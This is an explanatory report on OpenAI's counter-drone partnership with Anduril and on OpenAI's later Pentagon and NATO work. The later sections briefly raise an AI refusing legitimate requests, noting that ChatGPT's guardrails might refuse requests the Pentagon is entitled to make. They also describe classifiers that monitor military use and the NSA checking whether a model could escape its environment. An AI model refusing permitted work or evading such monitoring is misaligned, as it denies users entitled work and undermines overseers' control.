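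The British military's inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked full communications with their headquarters. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little on recognising false alarms.

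On 2 April another Patriot unit fired at what its crew believed was an Iraqi ballistic missile. The target was a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed its pilot, Nathan White. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot deployments. This created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone.

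A Patriot missile is far more powerful than an interceptor such as Anvil, and a system used only against small drones at low altitude should encounter fewer crewed aircraft. But a person approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, and that person had more time to decide than an operator facing ten drones would have. Investigators could at least identify the criteria that the Tornado had matched. A language model has no written list of criteria, so engineers may be unable to find out why it mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat.

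## What has come of the partnership since?

By December 2026, two years after the announcement, no product, test or contract from OpenAI's partnership with Anduril had appeared in news coverage or interviews with executives. The companies may have done unpublicised work, and Pentagon budget papers or secret contracts could contain traces of it. Anduril's own progress is much better documented. Lattice, the software the two companies planned to improve, won a US Army competition for counter-drone work in 2025, and in 2026 JIATF-401 chose it as the common command-and-control software for drone defence.

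### What executives have said

The latest first-hand account of the partnership appears to be Schimpf's conversation with George, published on 28 January 2025. Schimpf described the problems the companies were working on but gave no results. In June The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI was "busy at work" with Anduril, but its only evidence was the December 2024 announcement. The same week, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's partnerships with the US government, told a conference that she had four projects under way, with the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry. The defence industry project could have included Anduril, but she gave few details.

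Mulligan said more in July 2025, when a moderator asked her about AI on the battlefield. "I would advise that we not start there," she replied, according to the transcript in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). She wanted more testing before anyone relied on the models in war, and suggested starting with military health care. Her advice was surprising because OpenAI had agreed to work on battlefield defences seven months earlier, though she may have been thinking of attacks rather than protecting a base.

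Mulligan also hoped that developers would train custom models on government data for jobs that have no commercial use. Apart from "little glimmers", she said, this was "not really happening" yet. OpenAI and Anduril had a very similar plan to train models on Anduril's records. If such a model had been nearly finished, it would have been an obvious example, but she never mentioned Anduril. She may not have counted Anduril's records as government data.

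UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) also does not mention Anduril, although a company would not normally announce a weapons project in an interview for former students. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, MIT Technology Review examined three places where the US military might be using OpenAI's models, including drone defence through Lattice. The daily.dev summary, *Where OpenAI's technology could show up in Iran*, presents this as a possibility and reports no confirmed use.

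### Why there may be no public results

Secrecy is one possible reason, since even contracts the Pentagon has announced can be hard to examine. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and many of the documents were heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Intercept used a law that covers government records, so an agreement between two private companies would be even harder to obtain.

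But secrecy does not explain the silence very well. Anduril has publicised Lattice's results in live-fire tests, and naming the supplier of a language model would tell an enemy little about how to defeat the system. Both companies were also eager to name each other in 2024.

The companies may also have quietly abandoned the work. They had set no deadline or performance target, so they could let the partnership lapse without announcing a failure. Engineers might have found that a language model was too slow or inconsistent, or that it added little to Anduril's specialised software. But neither company has announced an end to the partnership, and silence alone is weak evidence that it ended.

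A third possibility is that OpenAI's other military work absorbed the project. In July 2025 OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, so it no longer needed Anduril to reach military customers. By February 2026 it was working with two defence companies on voice control for groups of drones. Sources told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not choose targets. This explanation fits the public facts best, because OpenAI's military work grew while its work with Anduril disappeared from public view. But nothing published connects the two developments, and the companies may be continuing the project in private.

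### Lattice wins the Army's competition

In October 2025 the Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons at targets. This was apparently the competition the unit had opened in December 2024. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes an Army officer who said the competition had tested the technology in realistic conditions. The Army's notice gives no scores and does not name the losing companies.

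On 10 November Anduril announced that Lattice would run the Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M). The Army's existing network, IBCS, connects its air-defence radars, weapons and command posts, but officials complained that the equipment was too bulky to move and set up easily. IBCS-M is meant for troops on the move. According to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025), the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, wanted software that could serve both a platoon leader with small sensors spread across many vehicles and the commander of a fixed base. Janes reported that Anduril did not disclose the contract's cost or duration.

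Anduril supported its announcement with results from a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test site in Arizona. It said Lattice had connected within hours to a sensor and an effector that were new to the system, and had achieved "four out of four kills" in live firing. Connecting equipment this quickly would ease the compatibility problems that officials had described to Congress.

The four hits are much weaker evidence of reliability. If each interception succeeds independently, a system that stops only half of its targets has a one in 16 chance of hitting four in a row, and one that stops 80% has a 41% chance. In a mass attack by ten drones, a system that stops 80% has about an 11% chance of stopping them all, while one that stops 95% has about a 60% chance. Anduril did not say how fast the Yuma targets flew, whether they tried to evade the interceptors or whether several arrived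 together.

The Army used Lattice again in May 2026 at Flytrap 5.0, a live-fire exercise with allied forces in Lithuania. Participants connected more than 30 sensors and weapons to the software, and the Army evaluated 12 of them, according to Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*. Some companies that had never worked with Lattice connected their products during the exercise. The article mentions successful interceptions but gives no success rate.

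The article strongly criticises Lattice, arguing that software built to act faster than people can decide makes human approval a formality. It also raises the question of who would be responsible if the system attacked a civilian vehicle by mistake. The worry about human approval is reasonable when many drones arrive together, but fire control can be automated without automating the decision to fire, because software can aim and guide a weapon after a person has authorised the shot. The article does not report that Lattice fired without approval in Lithuania.

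None of these tests shows that Lattice contained OpenAI's technology. The Army's notice and DefenseScoop's report do not mention OpenAI, and the features Anduril advertised, such as combining sensor data and automating fire control, do not require a language model.

### The $20 billion agreement

On 13 March 2026 the Army signed an enterprise contract with Anduril. The contract sets prices and terms so that government offices can order the company's commercial products without negotiating each time. It replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements. It runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for five more.

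News reports focused on the contract's value of up to $20 billion, but U.S. Army (2026) describes this as the maximum, not a sum the government has committed. The Army also said the contract would not replace competition for future programmes. If the government spent the full amount over ten years, it would spend an average of $2 billion a year, about twice Anduril's estimated revenue for 2024.

In the first big counter-drone order, JIATF-401 agreed to pay $87 million, about 0.4% of the wider agreement's ceiling, to make Lattice the common command-and-control platform for counter-drone systems sold through the government's online marketplace. Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026) reported that any federal agency could buy Anduril's products under the agreement, and that Anduril expected the government to move more of its spending to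 it to get larger discounts.

JIATF-401 wanted a common platform because equipment from different suppliers often could not share data. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said the task force's own tests had shown the need for one and a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it, according to Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*. Scher, the task force's spokesman, gives no test results and does not compare Lattice with rival software, so his article explains the decision to use common software better than the choice of Anduril's.

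A common platform also means that a fault in Lattice could affect many bases at once, and the more equipment the government connects to it, the harder it will be to switch to another supplier. The agreement could be valuable to OpenAI if Anduril ever added OpenAI's models to Lattice, because federal agencies well beyond the armed forces could then use them. Neither the Army nor Scher mentioned OpenAI when announcing the agreement.

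### The Falcon Peak exercise

In September 2026 US Northern Command held Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long counter-drone exercise at Yuma. It was the fourth in a series and the first to concentrate on the southern border, where officials say drug cartels use drones to smuggle drugs and watch US troops. Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, describes how the organisers divided the trials into three lanes:

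- **Interceptor drones**, which bring down other drones.
- **Shotgun-based systems**, which fire at drones.
- **Sensors**, which detect drones and help operators decide whether they are hostile.

At least 20 companies took part, and they had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice. It was the first time Lattice had served as the exercise's shared network and as the standard for judging the companies' products. Robert Fletcher, who leads the proving ground's sensor team, said customers had usually brought their own copy of Lattice to earlier tests, but this time the test organisation ran the software. His eventual aim was for the armed forces to be able to buy any counter-drone product, move it to another base and plug it in.

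This design makes it easier to compare sensors and weapons, because they all connect to the same software. It is less useful for judging Lattice, because the organisers did not run a competing command system beside it. If a radar's tracks arrived late, the cause might be the radar, Lattice or the connection between them. The design also gives suppliers a strong reason to build their products around Anduril's software.

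Fletcher said there were between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone, but it is unclear whether he meant per company or in total. Even with 30 attempts per company, a weapon that stopped 24 drones might have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%.

### How JIATF-401 uses AI agents

JIATF-401 used AI at Falcon Peak to help choose equipment, not to defend a base. Ross told reporters that his staff had put the test data into a central store called the "tech arsenal". AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, then searched the data and compared products tested at different times during the exercise. Ross promised purchasing decisions in "days, not weeks".

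In Vincent's *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (2026), Ross gives the example of his staff asking for a radar that detects small drones between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000. The system would search ten years of tests and return a table of suitable radars, ranked by performance.

This is a sensible job for a language model, because nobody has to act within seconds and staff can check the answer against the original test reports. The ranking could still mislead them by hiding differences between tests. The Pentagon published common standards for counter-drone tests only in 2026, so a radar tested in 2019 may have faced easier targets or different weather than one tested at Falcon Peak. Ross acknowledged that the answers were "only as good as the data that goes into it" and that AI did some tasks better than others.

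He did not say whose models the agents use. They could be OpenAI's, but Google and xAI also supply models to the US military. Even if the task force uses OpenAI's models, comparing test results in an office is different from putting a model inside Lattice and would not need Anduril's involvement.

### Drones over US bases in late 2026

The task force was buying equipment amid a reported surge in unauthorised drone flights over military bases and other sensitive sites, including Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. The size of the increase is uncertain because most detailed counts are classified. Cory Siskind, chief executive of Base Operations, which sells threat-analysis software, says the head of Northern Command has put incursions at one or two a day across military installations (Vincent, 2026, *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions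 surge*).

That rate would mean 365 to 730 incursions a year. The military recorded 350 detections over its domestic installations in 2024, so the new estimate could mean anything from almost no change to a doubling, if officials counted the same kinds of flight. Siskind added that the commander could not say whether there were more drones or whether better equipment was detecting more of them. He had raised the same doubt about the earlier figures. The Pentagon's inspector general nevertheless visited ten installations where incursions had occurred and called for immediate attention.

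Stopping these drones can endanger other aircraft because jamming may disrupt an airliner's communications or satellite navigation. On 9 November 2026, the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on how to test and use counter-drone equipment in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration will assess the risks of each proposed system and can restrict the surrounding airspace, according to Vincent's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments did not publish the agreement.

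That day Ross warned officials that it was easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". He urged them to work out which drones they faced before buying anything, and said his task force had asked the intelligence agencies for assessments (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). His advice is useful because a hobbyist's drone that strays over a barracks calls for a very different defence from a drone carrying explosives towards a runway.

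Some units still lack basic tools for sorting drone sightings. Siskind said service members had told her that on recent deployments they typed each sighting into a spreadsheet and turned the results into a daily slide for their commander. One command used to send its data to another agency, wait two months for an analysis and get back slides that were already out of date. The Air Force has agreed to spend up to $2 million more, through early 2028, on Base Operations' software, which uses AI to compare flights across bases and suggest which to examine more closely. Siskind has an obvious interest in describing the old methods as inadequate. But if her account is accurate, some units were still doing by hand the sort of data analysis that OpenAI and Anduril had offered to speed up in 2024.

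## What military work has OpenAI taken on since?

While its partnership with Anduril dropped out of public view, OpenAI made its own agreements with the US armed forces for work well beyond drone defence. It won a Pentagon contract in June 2025. In 2026 it put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal AI service, joined a contest for voice-controlled drones, agreed to supply models for classified networks and began helping NATO. OpenAI also gave its military customers more freedom. In 2025 it said that every use had to comply with its usage policy, but by February 2026 it accepted "all lawful" uses, with a short list of exceptions for classified work.

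### The Pentagon contract of June 2025

The 2025 contract paid OpenAI up to $200 million to build prototypes with its most advanced models. OpenAI described a pilot programme to improve military health care, make purchasing data easier to use and strengthen cyber defence. The Pentagon's announcement, which the contracts database HigherGov reproduces, defined the scope more broadly and included "warfighting". OpenAI's examples fit within that scope, but its statement did not say that the contract also covered combat.

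It is unclear how much of the money OpenAI has received. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start, about 1% of the maximum. HigherGov still listed a value of $1,999,999 after the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. The actual amount could be higher, because a public database may miss later or classified orders. In October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov.

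Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. Biddle dates all four to July 2025, a month after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's. The papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit describe a much closer relationship than a software sale. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its operations and the threats it faced, and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its experts in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. One purpose was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", a category that includes many drones.

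The Pentagon could now give OpenAI information about threats, which was a possible alternative to Anduril's library of drone records. But Biddle does not report that the Pentagon shared any drone data.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to letting the companies forecast the dangers of their own products, which she saw as a conflict of interest. She said the forecasts they had published offered little evidence and focused on speculative threats. The developers know their unreleased models best, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, but it would still need someone without a commercial interest to check their answers.

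### Open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models, the smaller of which can run on a good laptop. By the autumn, companies that supply the armed forces were adapting them. EdgeRunner AI, a US start-up, fine-tuned the smaller model on military documents to answer questions on subjects such as combat medicine and cyber operations.

A model like gpt-oss works without an internet connection, and a unit can give it secret documents without sending them to anyone else. Both features would also suit a counter-drone post in the field. OpenAI has no control over copies of the model, so Anduril or any other weapons company could put gpt-oss into a product without signing an agreement with OpenAI.

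### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service for its 3 million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon had opened the service on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It already had more than a million users when OpenAI made its announcement, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

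OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists mostly clerical tasks, such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and producing compliance checklists. The company said the Pentagon's data would stay in a government system and would not help to train its commercial models. It also said the safeguards would support "all lawful uses".

That phrase came from the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that it prevented OpenAI from imposing its own view of which uses were acceptable. OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the arrangement. Some employees favoured it because they did not want to give xAI's chatbot, Grok, an advantage.

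Google and xAI had accepted the same clause and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests. ChatGPT could therefore refuse requests that the Pentagon had every right to make.

The military version of ChatGPT took nearly seven months to arrive. An OpenAI official had expected it in early July, but it went live on 31 August. A former defence official called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). One Pentagon agency builds the separate computing environment for such a model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. By the launch, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,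 2026). Those users are allowed to give the military version of ChatGPT sensitive information, but nothing classified.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want anyone to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. They spoke anonymously, and the "all lawful uses" clause contains no such limit, so either side could revise this intention. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too reliable a connection to be a good fit for combat. These requirements also count against using it at a counter-drone post under attack.

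An OpenAI official suggested that US Northern Command might use ChatGPT to plan operations, allocate resources or coordinate disaster relief. The command runs the Falcon Peak counter-drone exercises, but the official did not mention drones.

### The drone-swarm contest

Early in 2026, OpenAI joined a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms through two defence companies. Its part was to turn spoken orders into digital instructions. Sources told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, connect it to weapons or have authority over targets.

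This task is narrower than the ones OpenAI and Anduril described in 2024, and the rules on weapons in OpenAI's usage policy seem to allow it. But translation software can cause harm even if it doesn't choose targets. If it gets a spoken number wrong in a set of coordinates, the drones may go to the wrong place. The description of OpenAI's role also comes from unnamed people, two of whom supplied the details about weapons and targeting.

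Google, by contrast, told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the same contest, even though its submission had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). At the time, it was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The bid is compatible with that refusal if people give the swarm its orders, and it suggests that Anthropic objected to only some uses of military drones.

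### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal to sign a Pentagon contract opened the way for OpenAI's largest military commitment so far. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to put the companies' prototypes onto its classified networks. Anthropic would sign only if the contract prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected those terms. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which also threatened its business with other military suppliers.

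A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in applying that label, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, at the height of the dispute. Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", according to Biddle. In an explanation published the day after signing, OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It said it also wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

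OpenAI was soon no longer the only supplier. According to DW, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks around the start of May with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The Pentagon did not disclose the sums, and an official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts.

### Limits on classified work

OpenAI named three "red lines", uses that it would not allow:

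- **Surveillance:** mass surveillance within the United States.
- **Weapons:** directing autonomous weapons.
- **Automated decisions:** high-stakes decisions made by machine, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

OpenAI also described how it would keep the Pentagon within these limits. The models run only in the cloud, on servers where OpenAI operates its own safety checks. These include classifiers, smaller programs that examine requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. OpenAI employees with security clearances help the government use the models, and other cleared staff work on safety. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

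OpenAI promised not to put its models on edge devices, because a model aboard a weapon might control the weapon without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The same promise would keep the models off the computers in a Sentry tower or a vehicle running Lattice, unless Anduril has separate terms. A large base with a reliable connection could still use them through the cloud, for instance to summarise the night's drone sightings.

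The contract wording OpenAI published is looser than its red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's own directive on these weapons does not require a person to approve every attack. Some autonomous weapons could therefore comply with the contract but cross the red line, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its technical safeguards.

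OpenAI also anticipated the worry that the Pentagon might rewrite its policy. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The published extract dates the directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The rest of the contract may settle whether later changes apply. That question has mattered more since June, when the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

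Altman's summary was even looser. He said the agreement required "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot it fires.

### The amendments of 2 March

Critics first objected to the terms over surveillance. US agencies can buy personal information from data brokers, and an AI model can combine a person's location, finances and search history into a detailed profile. Fortune (2026) reported that some legal and policy experts saw a gap in the contract, because it allowed lawful uses and this kind of surveillance might be lawful. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

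Three days after signing the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language prohibiting the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one.

The amendments closed the gap critics had identified, at least on paper. But they cover only "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon might argue that they don't apply to information about Americans gathered during other work. They did not change the wording on weapons. Excluding the NSA also narrowed OpenAI's ambitions for the time being, since in 2024 OpenAI and Anduril had wanted the intelligence agencies to have the best AI available.

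### Protests and a resignation

OpenAI's employees objected more openly to this agreement than to the Anduril partnership. Before the agreement, some had signed an open letter with Google employees that backed Anthropic's limits and urged their own managers to insist on the same limits. In early March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and hardware, resigned over the deal. She said the company had announced it before properly settling the limits on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human authorisation. On 6 March protesters set up "killer robots" in front of the Capitol in Washington.

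Kalinowski complained mainly that OpenAI had moved too fast, and events partly support her. Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and it had to revise the surveillance terms within days.

At a staff meeting that week, Altman said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice about where its models worked well and would let the company build its own safety checks. But he said the government would make the operational decisions, and OpenAI's employees would have no say in whether a particular military action was right.

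A democratic argument for this arrangement is that voters can remove a government but not a technology company. Even Khlaaf, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told The Intercept in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that it was worrying to let private companies settle questions of warfare that are the state's responsibility. But Altman's position leaves operational decisions to the customer, which makes it harder for OpenAI to uphold assurances about particular uses, such as its 2024 statement to reporters that its work with Anduril would serve only defence against drones.

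Employees at Google had no more success. In late April, hundreds of them asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that they would have no way of knowing whether it caused harm. Google was among the seven companies in the agreements announced that week.

### What the Pentagon asked for

A version of the 2025 contract in The Intercept's records, numbered P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to test and refine for the Pentagon. It defines them as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates".

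A lower refusal rate could be reasonable for some military work. A bomb-disposal technician might ask how the fuse of a captured attack drone works, and a public chatbot may refuse because the answer could also help someone build a bomb. But the definition does not distinguish questions like this from requests to select people for attack. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean a model with few safeguards or none.

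OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contains these words. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the Pentagon proposed them in a draft and removed them after OpenAI rejected them. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This is a narrower denial, since it would also be true if a later contract had replaced one that included the phrase.

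The Pentagon's handling of the document leaves some doubt about whether it is the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A separate paper shows that both sides signed version P00003 on 6 February, but the text they signed may differ from the copy The Intercept received.

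Evans's account means that the Pentagon did ask for models that seldom refuse, and only OpenAI's answer is in dispute. If the company did reject the request, this is a rare case where outsiders can see it holding to a limit. The later agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the section's entire text. Publishing the signed version of P00003 would help settle the dispute. The Intercept, which discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, had not received the signed version when it published the story in September 2026.

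The February agreement also allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that direct US operations abroad, according to Biddle. OpenAI's public explanation had presented its cleared employees mainly as a safeguard. Employees who help a command use a model every day are well placed to notice misuse, but their job is also to make the model more useful in war.

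The agreement also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government withheld entirely. Biddle found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but that comparison means little so far because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thought the records cast doubt on the companies' stated limits. She pointed out that the companies had signed contracts covering "autonomous systems" months before they began speaking of red lines on autonomous weapons. Her criticism is fair about the timing, but "autonomous systems" also covers drones that carry supplies or look for mines. Evans said the signed agreement contains the three limits OpenAI had announced.

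### NATO

By March 2026 OpenAI was considering work for NATO. Altman at first gave the impression that this would involve all of NATO's networks. A spokesperson corrected him, saying the company was considering only the unclassified ones, according to Techzine.

With OpenAI's help, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents during an exercise in November. Tucker reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) that the company also gave the alliance access to its most advanced models for cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anduril had promised in their 2024 announcement to protect "U.S. and allied forces", and OpenAI was now working directly with those allies to defend computer networks.

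## Can OpenAI's models be kept to defence against drones?

OpenAI could probably keep a small model close to its purpose if the model were built only to recognise drones, but a general language model would be much harder to restrict. Drone defence involves tracking and identifying aircraft, which also helps armed forces to attack. OpenAI's best way of monitoring its customers requires a network connection, which a base may lose during a raid. Since June 2026, US policy has also opposed letting any supplier switch off AI that the armed forces rely on.

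### What OpenAI's staff asked

On the day of the announcement, some OpenAI employees wrote on internal forums that they doubted the company could limit its technology to stopping drones, according to The Decoder's summary of messages that the Washington Post reviewed. They asked how OpenAI would prevent its use against aircraft with people aboard, or for other military purposes, and called for more transparency. One employee thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about its reputation. Others supported the partnership. It is unclear how many employees took each side.

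OpenAI's leaders replied quickly that the work was purely defensive. They argued that democratically elected governments should have advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This matters because the two companies had promised to protect "allied forces" as well as American ones. The published accounts do not mention any explanation from the executives of how they would keep the work defensive.

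It is hard to prevent a counter-drone system from being used against crewed aircraft. The system has to recognise helicopters and airliners so that its operator can avoid shooting at them, and the same ability would help an operator who wanted to shoot at them. OpenAI can't solve this by leaving crewed aircraft out of a model's training, because that would make accidents more likely. A safer design would train the model to recognise crewed aircraft and have separate software block any launch against anything it identifies as one. But that block would be in Lattice or the interceptor, where Anduril or its customer could change it without altering OpenAI's model.

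### The case for a defensive limit

As OpenAI had argued, stopping an attack drone protects people and need not kill anyone. Mistakes also tend to do less harm than in an attack. A crew might destroy a hobbyist's drone by mistake, whereas a mistaken air strike can kill a family. The main exceptions are falling debris and misidentified aircraft.

Drone defence also has boundaries that an inspector could check. The target is in the air, near a known site and usually approaching it. The inspector could use the system's record of the target's track to check whether each interception met those conditions. It is much harder to find out whether a summary of intelligence reports contributed to a raid three weeks later.

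Emelia Probasco, the former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, made a broader case for such partnerships in a Washington Post op-ed on 23 December 2024. CSET's *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024) records that the op-ed discussed OpenAI and Anduril. Earlier that month she had told GZERO Media that the armed forces need Silicon Valley's expertise to stay at the forefront of technology. She also worried about the military and Silicon Valley becoming too close, and recalled the early days of social media, when people expected Silicon Valley to "save the day". Her argument does not depend on the work staying defensive, so it supports the partnership more than it supports limiting the work to defence against drones.

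### How drone defence can help an attack

A defender who follows a drone's track backwards learns roughly where it took off. Radio receivers can sometimes also locate the person flying it. A commander may then fire on the launch site or the operator. A model that helped sort the sensor data would have done the same work for that attack as in a purely defensive mission.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. They expect it to choose and use weapons "on both offense and defense", and they have little reason to exaggerate its offensive uses, because they want the United States to field more of it. They give Anduril's Lattice as an example of the software that drone makers supply to coordinate their own aircraft, which in Anduril's case include attack drones. Anduril also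 leads one of two teams developing prototypes for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which extends well beyond drone defence. If Anduril added an OpenAI model to Lattice to combine reports, it might be able to use the same feature in its other work.

Good defences also change what commanders are willing to do. A force that can stop most drones can hold an outpost it would otherwise abandon, or bomb an enemy with less fear of retaliation. Helmets and bunkers have a similar effect, so this is a weak reason to refuse drone defence in particular. But it does mean OpenAI can't fully separate protecting troops from helping them to fight.

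How easily a model can be repurposed depends on its design. A model that receives radar tracks and returns one of five labels can't plan a raid, but a general model that summarises reports about drones can also summarise reports about suspected militants if given different documents. OpenAI's promise would therefore be more credible for a specialised model, but the companies never made clear which kind they intended to build.

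In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also created one office to manage both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). JIATF-401 coordinates closely with that office. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon memo originally described the task force as part of the office, but a corrected copy dropped that line. Managing both kinds of system together gives the Pentagon more reason to buy software that can serve both purposes.

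### Should companies set limits at all?

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Palmer Luckey argued that elected governments should decide how the armed forces use technology. He said that expecting a defence company to be more selective about its customers than the law requires meant wanting a "corporatocracy", according to Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. He argued that such selectiveness would give executives control over foreign policy that belongs to elected officials.

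Luckey's argument is strongest when a company is the only source of something the country needs, and weaker when the armed forces can use another supplier. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, so Google's refusal did not decide government policy. Elected legislators have also left many of the detailed rules to the Pentagon, whose officials can rewrite them without a vote.

Given Luckey's view, Anduril seems unlikely to press the Pentagon to respect a limit that the law does not impose. But he was not discussing OpenAI's terms, and a company can hold his view and still honour a contract.

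### Contracts and usage policies

OpenAI could use its contract to forbid Anduril from applying its models to crewed aircraft, ground targets or people. It could also require Anduril to record each interception and let OpenAI inspect the records. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the 2024 agreement includes any of these terms. Even a strict contract might bind only Anduril, unless Anduril passed the same terms on to its military customers.

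Punishing a violation would be difficult. OpenAI's stated remedy in its 2026 agreement for classified work is to terminate the contract. In drone defence, that would take software away from soldiers who may have had no part in the violation. It would also antagonise a customer that had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms.

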